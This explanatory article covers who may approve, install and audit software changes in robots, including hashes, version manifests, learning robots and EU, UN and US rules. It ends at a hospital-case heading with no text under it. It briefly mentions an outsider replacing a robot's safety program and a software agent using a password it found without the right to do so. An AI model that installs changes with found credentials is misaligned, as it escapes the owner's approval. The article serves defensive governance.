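# Who authorises a robot's software upgrades: approving, installing and auditing new programs in autonomous machines

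## What counts as a robot software upgrade

A robot software upgrade is any lasting change to what a robot runs. This includes changes to its program code, the learned numbers inside its neural networks, the packaged abilities that let it do new tasks, the written instructions that steer its planning, and its settings. Warehouse carriers, factory arms, four-legged inspection robots and humanoids can all receive these changes long after purchase. Most come from the manufacturer or another company, but in some newer systems they come from software on the robot itself.

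Update authority is the recognised right to decide whether a given change may take effect. It differs from the technical ability to make the change, and a person, company or program can easily have one without the other.

The decision matters more for a robot than for a phone because a robot has motors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that physical motion can amplify an error in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it.

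### The layers, from the motors up

Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers: the physical parts, the system software, the decision-making software, and the cloud services that support them. A finer division is more useful for working out who should approve what, because different people often supply the pieces.

Firmware is the lowest layer of a robot's software, made up of small programs in the chips that drive the joints and read the sensors. It turns commands into current in the motors, so a bad version can override limits set by the software above it. Feng and colleagues list possible results that include excessive speed and torque, and a joint lock that releases while the robot is holding a heavy load.

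The operating system runs above the firmware, together with middleware, which carries messages between the robot's programs. Faults in these layers tend to hurt people indirectly. Small delays in perception or control can push a robot off its path without triggering any fail-safe, according to studies reviewed by Feng and colleagues. Updates can also change the numbering that programs rely on. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, which cover the company's four-legged inspection robot, record that a system update to Spot's add-on computer changed the number of the five-volt pin from 133 to 440. An older program that used that pin to switch a warning light could stop working even though nobody had edited it.

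The safety controller is a separate computer that monitors the laser scanners and cuts power to the motors when something comes too close. A bad change to its software removes the last protection for people nearby when everything else fails. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an industrial transport robot whose safety program an outsider could replace. After the replacement, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer has since fixed the fault.

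Motion control turns a planned path into speeds and forces. Even a legitimate update can change how a robot moves in ways people don't expect. *Software Updates*, a set of instructions from Universal Robots, a large maker of robot arms, warns owners that "robot motions might change" after an update. Someone who has learned over months where the arm swings may now be standing in its path.

Changing a robot's settings can be as much an upgrade as changing its code. Version 4.0.0 of Spot's software added an option that turns off the protection against unexpectedly fast arm movement, and version 4.1.0 added an experimental route planner that lets the robot stray up to 6 metres from its recorded path, instead of the default 1.5. Using either option in a single command is not an upgrade, but saving a program that uses it every time is, because the change lasts.

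Learned model weights, the numbers that training produces, determine what the robot recognises and, in vision-language-action models (networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement), how it moves. Nobody can tell by reading the weights that a robot has become worse at seeing a crouching person. Checks designed for ordinary code also tend to miss weights. Secure boot, the chain of checks a computer makes on its own software as it starts, extends through the operating system kernel. The weights usually load after that and, according to Feng and colleagues, need a separate check.

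A skill is a packaged program or learned behaviour that lets a robot do a new task. Update 5.1 let Spot pass through automatic doors, including access-controlled ones once the owner has integrated them. The Robot Report wrote that 18 trial customers had used this skill on 2,500 doors by the time of the announcement. According to Boston Dynamics' *a new perspective for facilities inspection*, the same update gave every customer seven dances, with a reminder to run them at a safe distance from people. Even when door-opening works correctly, it can bring a moving robot into a room where nobody expects one.

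Many newer robots also have a planner, a language model that breaks an instruction into steps. Another company may supply this model. Abdullahi (2026), in *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog 'Spot' to See, Think, and Act*, reports that Spot's new reasoning ability comes from a Google DeepMind model. The planner's prompt is plain text that someone can edit in a minute. Feng and colleagues give the example of "clean the spill", which a robot can do safely only after identifying the liquid. If someone deletes the instruction to check the liquid, the robot may spread solvent across a floor where people walk.

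Memory holds maps, saved experience and notes on past failures. An outdated map can send a carrier down what is now a footpath. Calibration holds the software's measurements of the robot's own body. An error of one degree at the shoulder of a 1.3-metre arm puts the hand about 2.3 centimetres from where the software calculates it to be, which is enough to pinch a finger.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompts, memory, skills, tools and controller code around a robot's learned models the "harness". The term is useful because a new harness can make a robot behave very differently even when the models' weights are unchanged.

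### How a change arrives

The most familiar kind of upgrade is one the maker sends over the internet. In November 2026 the Chinese company Noetix Robotics sent version 3.2.0 to its humanoid Bumi. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) lists voice access to an audio service, music for the dances, cloud control of several robots at once, and a storage sequence that starts by itself when the battery falls below 5%. The last two affect when the robot moves and who can make it move, and they came in the same package as the entertainment features.

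A technician can also install an upgrade by hand, and a single file can change several layers of the robot's software. In Universal Robots' *Update Procedure*, the technician copies a file to a USB stick, plugs it into the control box and starts the installation from the handheld screen. The control box reboots, and the firmware in the box and the screen is updated. When someone presses ON, the firmware in the joints also updates if a newer version is available.

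Skills can come from robot app stores, and their authors may be unknown to both the robot's maker and its owner. A robot can also change without receiving a software package, by continuing to learn while it works. The new program may also be found or written by the robot's own software agent, a program that uses a language model to pursue tasks with some independence. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent rewrites the robot's software after failures, but only humans may change the tests.

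### Who has a say, and who merely has access

The maker builds the robot and usually writes the lower layers of its software. The integrator combines the robot with grippers, conveyors and scanners into a working installation. The owner pays for the installation and runs the site, and the user gives the robot its daily orders. Skill developers write additions to the software. Public authorities set conditions for machines that can injure people. The robot's own agent can also propose or make changes, although it is nobody's employee or supplier.

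These parties give conflicting advice, sometimes for good reasons. Universal Robots tells owners that they must keep the software up to date to operate its robot arms safely. Robotiq, which sells a palletising system that runs on those arms, tells its customers to update the arm's software only when necessary and to contact its support team first. Robotiq has reason to be careful, since a new version of the arm's software may not work with its product.

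But not updating also carries risk. A safety notice from Universal Robots covers versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, in which certain network services could keep running although the screen showed them as disabled. An outside party could then have moved the arm while an operator was within reach. The company calls this unlikely, knows of no case in the field, and notes that a user would first have to open connections that are closed by default. The remedy is still an update. An owner who follows Robotiq's advice needs somebody to decide whether this update is "truly necessary", and whoever decides is exercising update authority.

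Universal Robots' *Remote Update Guide PolyScope 5* explains how to install software over a network. This requires a USB drive in the control box and a login to the root account, which has full control of the computer. Anyone with this access can install the file, whether or not the site's owner has agreed.

Passwords narrow the gap between being able to change a robot's software and having the right to. Chan, Chow and Tang describe two on the same make of arm: a system password for programming and system settings, and a safety password for the limits on where and how the arm may move. A factory can give the first to the programmer and the second to the safety engineer. But a correct password shows only that whoever entered it knew it. That could be a contractor who kept the password after the job ended and no longer has the right to use it, or an agent that found it in a configuration file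 and never had that right.

Conversely, an owner may have the right to refuse a maker's update but no technical means of doing so.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

To approve a change, people need to identify exactly which change they mean. They can do this with a hash, a short string of digits that a fixed calculation produces from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and altering a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can, in practice, construct a second file that matches. A version number is not enough to identify a file, because anyone can label any file "5.1".

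Industrial robots already have a simpler version of this. MiR's *Safety configuration file*, a manual page for the MiR250 mobile robot, lists five checksums, one for the safety controller and two each for the front and rear scanners. An owner can compare these with the current values on the robot, and a difference means that someone has modified the configuration. Each checksum has eight hexadecimal digits, which allows about 4.3 billion possible values. That is enough to expose an accidental edit but too few to stop a determined person from finding a different configuration with the same checksum, which is why update systems use much longer hashes.

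A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who approved it, so the approver adds a digital signature. The approver produces the signature by combining the file's hash with a signing key, which is a secret number. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check the signature but can't make one. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the file is safe or that the signer had the right to approve it, and the key must be protected separately because anyone who obtains it can sign files.

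The word "signature" can mislead here because it does not always mean that someone approved an upgrade. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, uses digital signatures to establish which programs may join the robot's internal network, as Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robot Operating System 2*. Recognising a program on the network is different from approving its latest version. In Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature with Safety Changes*, a signature is an identifier for the current safety program. An engineer who deploys a safety change deletes the old identifier and generates a new one. An auditor can see from the new value that something changed, but not whether a second person agreed to it.

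A version manifest lists every component the robot runs, with the version and hash of each. Somebody can hash and sign the manifest itself, and that signature covers the whole combination.

### Seven components and 128 robots

In this invented example, a warehouse robot carries boxes between shelves, and seven of its components have new versions pending. The hashes are shortened to their first four digits.

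| Component | Supplier | Old version | New version | What the new version does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive firmware | Maker | 3.1 (9f41) | 3.2 (c07a) | Reports motor temperature |
| Operating system | Maker | 22 (1be8) | 24 (5d33) | Closes security holes |
| Safety configuration | Integrator | 7 (e650) | 8 (02fd) | Shortens the stopping zone from 2.0 m to 1.0 m |
| Motion control | Maker | 5.0 (7a9c) | 5.1 (b814) | Raises top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s |
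| Recognition weights | Model supplier | May (46d2) | June (f39b) | Recognises new box types |
| Shelf-picking skill | Skill developer | 1.4 (8c05) | 1.5 (30ae) | Reaches the top shelf |
| Planner prompt | Owner | 11 (d771) | 12 (6ef0) | Gives priority to urgent orders |

Each of the seven components can be old or new independently of the others, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible robots.

Now suppose that each supplier installs its own new version on a robot otherwise running the old versions, tests it thoroughly and approves it. Together the suppliers have tested seven combinations, and the robot already in service makes eight. The other 120 remain untested, including the one the warehouse is about to run, which has all seven new versions.

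The table contains a trap of exactly this kind. The robot must be able to stop within the zone that its scanners watch. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by two: 0.72 metres at the old speed and 1.62 metres at the new one. (Reaction time, left out here, would lengthen both.)

The maker tests the faster motion control with the old 2-metre zone, and the robot stops within 1.62 metres. The integrator tests the shorter 1-metre zone at the old speed, and the robot stops within 0.72 metres. Both approvals are sound, but a robot with both changes needs 1.62 metres to stop and has only 1. It reaches the person at about 1.1 metres per second, nearly its old driving speed. Both changes appear in 32 of the 128 possible combinations, so a quarter of them have this fault, and none of the seven separate tests reveals it.

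A safety controller that enforced its own speed limit would catch the mistake if someone had set the limit to match the new zone. That requirement links two components, and no single supplier is responsible for it. Feng and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on faults that spread through robots. They find that the main risk lies less in one vulnerable module than in a broken contract between modules. One part's output can pass every local test and still fail to meet the next part's requirements.

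For many products, 128 possibilities is too high a count. A maker that ships all its components as one numbered release reduces the count to two. Version rules also reduce it. Universal Robots requires arms on version 5.4.3 or earlier to move up one minor version at a time, and MiR states a minimum software version, 2.14.0, for its safety configuration.

But they work best where one company controls everything, and much of robotics is moving away from that. Macenski and colleagues consider it a strength of ROS 2 that users can replace components or take only the ones they need. The Robotiq customer already relies on two suppliers for one arm.

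Of the 128 possible combinations, someone needs to test and approve only the one the robot will end up running and any it runs on the way there. A carrier that installs its seven updates on seven successive nights works for a day with each of six intermediate combinations before it reaches the final one. Signing the seven components separately doesn't approve a combination, but signing the manifest can, if the signer has tested the combination it lists.

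### Learning on the job

The seven-line manifest leaves out memory and calibration because nobody releases new versions of those. The robot rewrites both as it works, and some robots rewrite their weights too.

Suppose the warehouse robot keeps dropping boxes in the cold-storage aisle and is allowed to learn from its failures. After a few dozen attempts, it has adjusted the weights that control its grip, without a technician's visit or a new file. The label still reads "June", but the hash of the weights no longer matches the manifest, because they are no longer the weights that somebody approved.

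Researchers who study such robots define the result as a new version. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed humanoid by its control policy, perception, memory, workflow and body (including calibration). The robot acts in a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, while all five stay fixed. A slow loop, over hours to months, uses accumulated experience to commit a change to one or more of them. They add that the five are coupled. A new entry in the skill library may also require a change in the control policy, so a robot that learns can produce the same mismatches between components that the warehouse suppliers did.

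Zhou and colleagues call each retained state a generation. A change belongs to the next generation if the robot's improvement process keeps it and it persists beyond the episode in which it arose. By this test, a robot that grips harder for a slippery box has been upgraded if it grips harder from then on, but not if it returns to normal afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also count an outside training server as part of the system when the robot's improvement process calls on it and the result is written back, so a change learned off the robot can still be an upgrade.

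New versions of a robot's software can follow one another quickly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that used a method called DayDreamer to learn to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, and then adapted to being pushed within ten minutes. Another system, TTT-Parkour, scans unfamiliar ground, rebuilds it in simulation and retrains a humanoid's policy there, also in under ten minutes. A robot that committed one change every ten minutes would go through 48 versions in an eight-hour shift. If twenty such robots of the same model started the day with identical software and learned separately, each would be running different software by the end of it.

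A manifest that listed only the robot's main policy would not record some of this learning. ResFiT, another method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, freezes the main policy and trains a small add-on that corrects each step. The main policy's hash never changes, so the manifest would still match even though the robot moved differently. The add-on therefore needs its own line in the manifest, and so do memory and calibration.

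This definition is very broad. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) likewise counts retained changes to memory, tools, skills, harness or policy as continual improvement. Under a literal reading, even a note in the robot's memory that aisle 4 floods when it rains is a software upgrade. This breadth is tolerable because the definition determines only what belongs in the record. An owner can approve map notes in advance as a class and still require a person to review every new set of weights. Notes that could affect people's safety, such as one saying that aisle 4 is always empty of people, would also deserve review.

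## What the law requires when a robot's software changes

Most lasting changes to a robot's software need no official's permission. For example, an owner can usually decide alone to add a note about a wet floor to the robot's map. Other changes can require a company to reassess the whole machine, and lawmakers identify these changes in three ways.

Under the European Union's machinery rules, whoever makes a significant change that the manufacturer did not plan must reassess the machine. Under United Nations rules for road vehicles, an authority certifies how the manufacturer prepares and sends updates, then leaves most individual updates to the manufacturer. Under American medical device law, the regulator can approve a range of changes before anyone makes them. A robot can come under more than one set of rules, and several of the European ones start only in 2027 or 2028.

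### When a changed machine counts as a new one

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, covers factory arms, warehouse carriers and most other machines with powered moving parts. It applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes most road vehicles, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and many household appliances, so it probably doesn't cover robot vacuum cleaners.

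The Regulation's term for a change that triggers a new assessment is "substantial modification". A change has to meet all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that the existing safety control system must be modified to handle, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

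The last condition narrows the definition a great deal. A new program that makes a robot more dangerous falls outside the definition unless someone needs to add a guard, a sensor or a stronger mounting because of it.

Under Article 18, a person or company that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. It must assess the risks, compile the technical documentation, declare on its own responsibility that the machine complies, and keep the paperwork for at least ten years. For an ordinary robot arm, the company can do this assessment itself. It needs an outside body if the machine uses machine learning for a safety function whose behaviour can keep evolving. When the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine. Private individuals who alter their own robots for their own use are exempt.

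Importers and distributors face a stricter test. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in such a way that its compliance "might be affected", even if the change doesn't require a new guard. A dealer who loads a new skill onto a customer's robot could therefore legally become its manufacturer, even though a factory that loaded the same skill itself would not.

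The words "foreseen or planned" matter most for the maker's own updates. A maker that assessed a speed increase before selling the robot, and tested the brakes for it, has clearly planned that increase. It is much less clear that a sentence in the manual about "future software improvements" would count as planning. The Machinery Regulation sets no standard for how specific the plan must be. If a maker sends out an unplanned update that meets the other conditions, it must assess the machine again, as an outsider would.

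### Duties that the robot's design must meet

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the safety requirements that a machine must meet when it first reaches the market. Several determine what the owner can find out about later software changes.

Section 1.1.9 requires protection against both accidental and deliberate corruption. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends. The machine must be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to that software or its configuration, including legitimate ones. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation.

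This is close to requiring a version manifest, but only for the software the machine needs to operate safely. The section doesn't mention hashes, so a plain list of version numbers might satisfy it.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, sets the retention periods. The control system must allow a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold or enters service. The log must cover five years from each upload, so a version installed on 1 March 2027 stays in it until 1 March 2032. Where a machine has self-evolving behaviour and software provides its safety functions, the control system must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep each item for one year.

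Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The text is unclear on whether an owner may use them for an internal audit or an insurance claim. The five-year log covers only safety software, so a new planner prompt or new weights for recognising boxes might not appear there, although section 1.1.9 would still require some evidence of the change. Owners who want a complete history will have to keep their own records.

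Under the same section, a learning robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the ban explicitly includes the learning phase. "Operators" here includes the people who install, adjust and maintain the machine, as well as the person who gives it daily orders.

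The warehouse robot mentioned earlier learned to hold slippery boxes more firmly. Its new weights are part of its planned evolution if the manufacturer foresaw that kind of learning, assessed the hazards and capped the grip force. A robot that learned to save time by cutting across a footpath outside its permitted area would break the rule, even if it never hit anyone.

The Regulation doesn't specify who is responsible for a change that the manufacturer did not foresee and no human made. Article 18 applies to a "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification, and a robot is neither. The original manufacturer is the obvious candidate, because it sold a machine that could change itself in a forbidden way. But an owner who allowed a software agent to install programs might also have carried out the modification through that agent.

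### Certifying the company that sends the updates

Carmakers send so many software updates that an official could hardly examine each one, so UN Regulation No. 156 has an authority examine the carmaker's update process instead. The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit software updates, so it would apply to a driverless delivery van but not to a robot that carries goods around a warehouse.

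The original 2021 text, which Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces in English, requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for identifying, checking, delivering and recording updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The authority can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The authority, or a technical service working for it, also tests a vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

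*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes an audit in which manufacturers submit their management systems and the agency interviews the people involved.

Suppose a certified carmaker wants to change its steering software. It has to work through several questions before the update goes out:

- Which vehicles should receive the update, and is it compatible with the last known hardware and software in each?
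- Which other systems depend on the steering software?
- Does the update affect anything that an authority has approved, or add a function that the vehicle did not have at approval?
- Has the update passed its tests?

If the update doesn't affect the approved characteristics, the carmaker records its reasoning and releases the update. If it does affect them, the carmaker contacts the authority, which may extend the existing approval or ask for more tests.

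An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software in a vehicle to its approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation, so the identifier for steering, covered by Regulation No. 79, is R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through the vehicle's diagnostic port and look it up in the manufacturer's register, which lists every relevant piece of software with its version and "integrity validation data", such as a hash.

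The identifier changes only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars can show the same R79SWIN and run slightly different steering software. To tell them apart, the inspector needs the register and a way to compare the hashes. Officials are still working out how later amendments apply. According to a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, they require an identifier for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system.

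Some of the rules concern installation. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state, and it must have enough power to do so before the update begins. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update will change. If finishing the installation takes a skilled action, such as recalibrating a sensor, the update can proceed only when a person with that skill is present or in control of the process.

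Robot makers could adopt nearly all of this. The check against each vehicle's last known configuration would have caught the warehouse's mismatch between speed and stopping zone, if somebody had tested that combination. But the approach depends on the manufacturer judging honestly and competently whether an update affects an approved characteristic. It also assumes that one company controls the updates and makes no provision for skill developers unconnected to the maker, so it is a poor fit for a robot with an app store.

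### Approving a range of changes in advance

A company that sells medical software based on machine learning often knows from the start that it will retrain the model. Under ordinary US rules, a significant retraining could require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again.

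The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will receive the new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

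In February 2020, before the law was passed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that tells a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The manufacturer was early in using a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications, as the FDA pointed out in its 2021 action plan for medical software that uses AI.

A hypothetical surgical robot illustrates the limits of such a plan. Its camera software outlines blood vessels on the surgeon's screen. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from more hospitals, provided that each new version finds at least 92% of the vessels in a fixed test and raises false alarms in no more than 5% of the images. A version that finds 94% of the vessels with false alarms in 4% of the images needs no new application, but one that finds 97% with false alarms in 7% does, because it exceeds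 the false alarm limit. Letting the software steer the instrument around a vessel would be outside the plan whatever its test results, because the FDA never assessed the robot for that function.

The test is the weak point in the plan, because a manufacturer that keeps retraining its software until a version passes the same fixed test will eventually get a pass partly by luck. The regulator may not see individual versions before they are used on patients, so it has to catch this problem when it reads the plan.

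The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, the category with its strictest product requirements. Under Article 43(4) of the 2024 text, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

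The AI Act defines substantial modification differently from the Machinery Regulation. In the AI Act it is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change can meet this definition even if it doesn't require a new guard or a stronger mounting. A company that has shown its change is not a substantial modification under one law still has to check the other.

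### Security updates and reports of attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, creates a duty to change software, whereas the rules discussed so far limit changes. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including most robots, but excludes medical devices and type-approved road vehicles.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA,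 the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

The network fault in Universal Robots' arms would probably not have triggered the rule on exploited vulnerabilities, because the company knew of no attack that had used it. A single confirmed attack would have required the company to report the fault within 24 hours.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally of at least five years, and generally provide security updates free of charge. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from new functions, so an owner could fix a vulnerability without also accepting a change such as a new top speed.

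Automatic installation is the default only "where applicable", and users must be able to opt out. The Act's preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so a factory can probably still decide when to update a robot arm. The manufacturer must make the fix available, but the Act doesn't require the factory to install it.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

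*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

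The more important change for robots is that the Omnibus takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct application. It does this by moving machinery from one part of the Act's Annex I to another, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

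The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect, including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 43, which contains the rule on predetermined changes. The Machinery Regulation's own exception for changes "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer may have a similar effect, but a maker of learning robots can't yet know how detailed its plan will have to be. Medical devices stay in the part of the annex to which the AI Act applies directly, so the rule on predetermined changes remains relevant to a surgical robot with high-risk AI.

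| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What starts later |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | The older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, applies | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 156, as applied in the EU | Applies to new vehicle types, and to new complete vehicles whose makers send updates affecting approved characteristics | New vehicles completed in stages, from 7 July 2029 |
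| US change control plans | Available to manufacturers that want one | No further date |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply | Remaining duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Not yet applicable | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | No dedicated requirements yet | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

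The vehicle dates come from the Vehicle Certification Agency.

As of December 2026, the EU's machinery rules do not yet require a five-year log of safety software. Even after the requirement takes effect on 20 January 2027, robots sold lawfully under the old Directive can stay in service without a log. An auditor who visits a factory in 2028 will probably find robots of the same model subject to different legal requirements because the factory bought them a few months apart.

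### A faster skill for a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm packs jars in an open cell, and a laser scanner stops it when somebody comes within 0.6 metres. An integrator built the cell and declared that it complied with the law. The factory then buys a packing skill from another firm. The skill raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second and its stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a pace safety engineers commonly assume, covers 0.48 metres in 0.3 seconds and 0.80 metres in 0.5 seconds, so the old zone is no longer large enough. At twice the speed, the moving arm also has four times the kinetic energy.

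If the factory installs the skill in December 2026, the Machinery Directive applies. The directive doesn't define substantial modification, so national authorities have issued guidance, as Germany's labour ministry did in 2015. Whether or not the factory counts as a manufacturer under that guidance, EU law requires employers to keep work equipment safe, so the factory can't lawfully run the faster arm with a zone that is too small.

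If the factory installs the skill in February 2027, the new definition applies. The change is digital and happens after the cell has entered service. Whether the manufacturer foresaw it depends on who counts as the manufacturer. A bare arm is usually partly completed machinery, because it can't perform a specific application until somebody adds a gripper and a task. In that case, the integrator is the manufacturer of the finished cell. If the integrator's risk assessment covered 1.0 metres per second with a larger zone, the factory can follow that plan without becoming the manufacturer. A higher top speed in the arm maker's brochure is probably not enough to show that the change was foreseen.

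If the integrator planned only for 0.5 metres per second, the skill clearly increases an existing risk, so the answer depends on what the faster arm needs.

| What the faster arm needs to be safe | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because a locked fence already protects people at that speed | No |
| A second scanner, which somebody must integrate into the safety controller | Yes |
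| A fixed fence with no connection to the safety controller | Probably not |
| A stronger mounting, so that the arm doesn't tip over | Yes |
| A larger stopping zone on the existing scanner | Unsettled |

The last row is the jar-packing cell. Read literally, the Machinery Regulation's definition applies when a change requires the "addition" of a guard or protective device, and the factory would only be changing a number in the existing one. But that number is part of the safety control system, and a wrong value could injure someone as badly as a missing scanner. The literal reading seems more likely to prevail, but a cautious factory would get the integrator's written assessment before relying on it. The factory can't avoid the question by leaving the zone unchanged, because the definition depends on what the change requires, not on what the factory does.

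It can also be unclear who carried out the modification. If the factory's own technician installed the skill, the factory did. If the skill developer installed it remotely at the factory's request, either company might qualify, and a contract between them may settle who pays without settling who is legally the manufacturer. The transitional article also doesn't expressly say that a substantial modification after 20 January 2027 brings a cell from 2024 under the new rules, though that is the natural reading.

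According to the preamble to the Omnibus, AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function, even inside a regulated product, so a skill that only packs jars faster would not be high-risk AI on safety-function grounds. If the skill also slowed the arm whenever its camera recognised a person, and the factory relied on this to protect people, it would have a safety function. If that function kept learning after installation, the factory could need an outside body to assess it.

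The integrator may also be at fault if it sold the cell under the new rules. Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A cell that allowed an added skill to move the robot too fast for its scanner to trigger a stop in time may never have complied.

If the factory becomes the manufacturer, it has to document a machine it didn't design, running software from at least two other companies. The Regulation allows national authorities to demand source code when they need it to check compliance, but gives customers no such right. The factory should therefore write access to the technical documents into its purchase contracts before anyone installs the skill.

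## Assigning the authority to approve and install changes

The law determines which company is responsible for a changed machine, but it rarely specifies who may approve a particular update. Whoever runs the robots has to assign that authority in writing. This means sorting changes by what they can affect, then naming who proposes, tests, approves, releases, installs and can stop each class of change. It is better to do this before an update is waiting, because by then someone is usually eager to install it.

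### Sorting changes into classes

What a change could do if it were wrong, or if its author meant harm, is a better guide to its risk than its file size or the supplier's label. One wrong digit in a scanner setting can put a person in hospital, while a new voice that fills several gigabytes probably can't. A label such as "minor improvements" can cover almost anything.

| Class | What a bad change could do | Examples |
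|---|---|---|
| Information | Send the robot to the wrong place, within areas and limits that somebody has already approved | Map corrections, delivery times |
| Access | Let an outsider in, or cut the robot off from its operators | Security patches, passwords, network settings |
| Task | Make the robot do something that nobody has assessed | New skills, planner prompts |
| Motion | Alter the robot's speed, force or path | Motion models, drive firmware, calibration |
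| Protection | Remove the last safeguard between a moving robot and a person | Safety-controller programs and settings |

Changes to the update system itself, such as a new signing key or a new approver, also belong in the protection class. Whoever controls them can authorise any other change, even though they don't directly move the robot.

An update package is classified by the most dangerous change it contains. The update for the humanoid robot Bumi combined music with cloud control of several robots, so a careful owner would review the whole package as at least a change to the robot's tasks.

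Some changes are riskier than they look. Deleting a no-go area from a map is a change to protection, not just to information, if that area is all that keeps the robot away from a staircase. Whoever wrote the change can suggest its class, but the approver should decide. If nobody can confidently classify a change, it should go into the highest class it might belong to.

### Why the author needs a second person

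Approving a change means deciding that this exact version, identified by its hash, may run on these robots. Releasing it means making the files available and setting the time. Installing it means putting the files on a robot and checking the result against the version manifest. One person can do several of these jobs, and in a small firm will have to, but whoever wrote the change should not be its only approver.

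Someone other than the author should approve a change, because an author who misunderstood the problem will usually write tests with the same misunderstanding. Someone who believes that the robots never carry more than 40 kilograms will test the brakes at 40 kilograms, and the brakes will pass. The author has also spent weeks on the change and wants to see it running. If one person can both write and approve changes, an attacker needs only that person's account. The same reasons apply when the author is a software agent. A robot can enforce the rule by refusing any update that lacks a second signature.

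The second person must be free to say no, which is hard for a junior engineer who reports to the author. They also need to see the test results themselves, because the author's summary isn't enough to judge the change.

Requiring a second approval slows changes down, and a manager who gets thirty map corrections a day will soon approve them without looking. It is better for the manager to approve small map corrections in advance as a class, within fixed limits, and check a few each week. That leaves time to review changes that can hurt somebody. A shop with one robot and one employee can ask the maker or a service company to act as the second approver.

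### Five changes in a hospital

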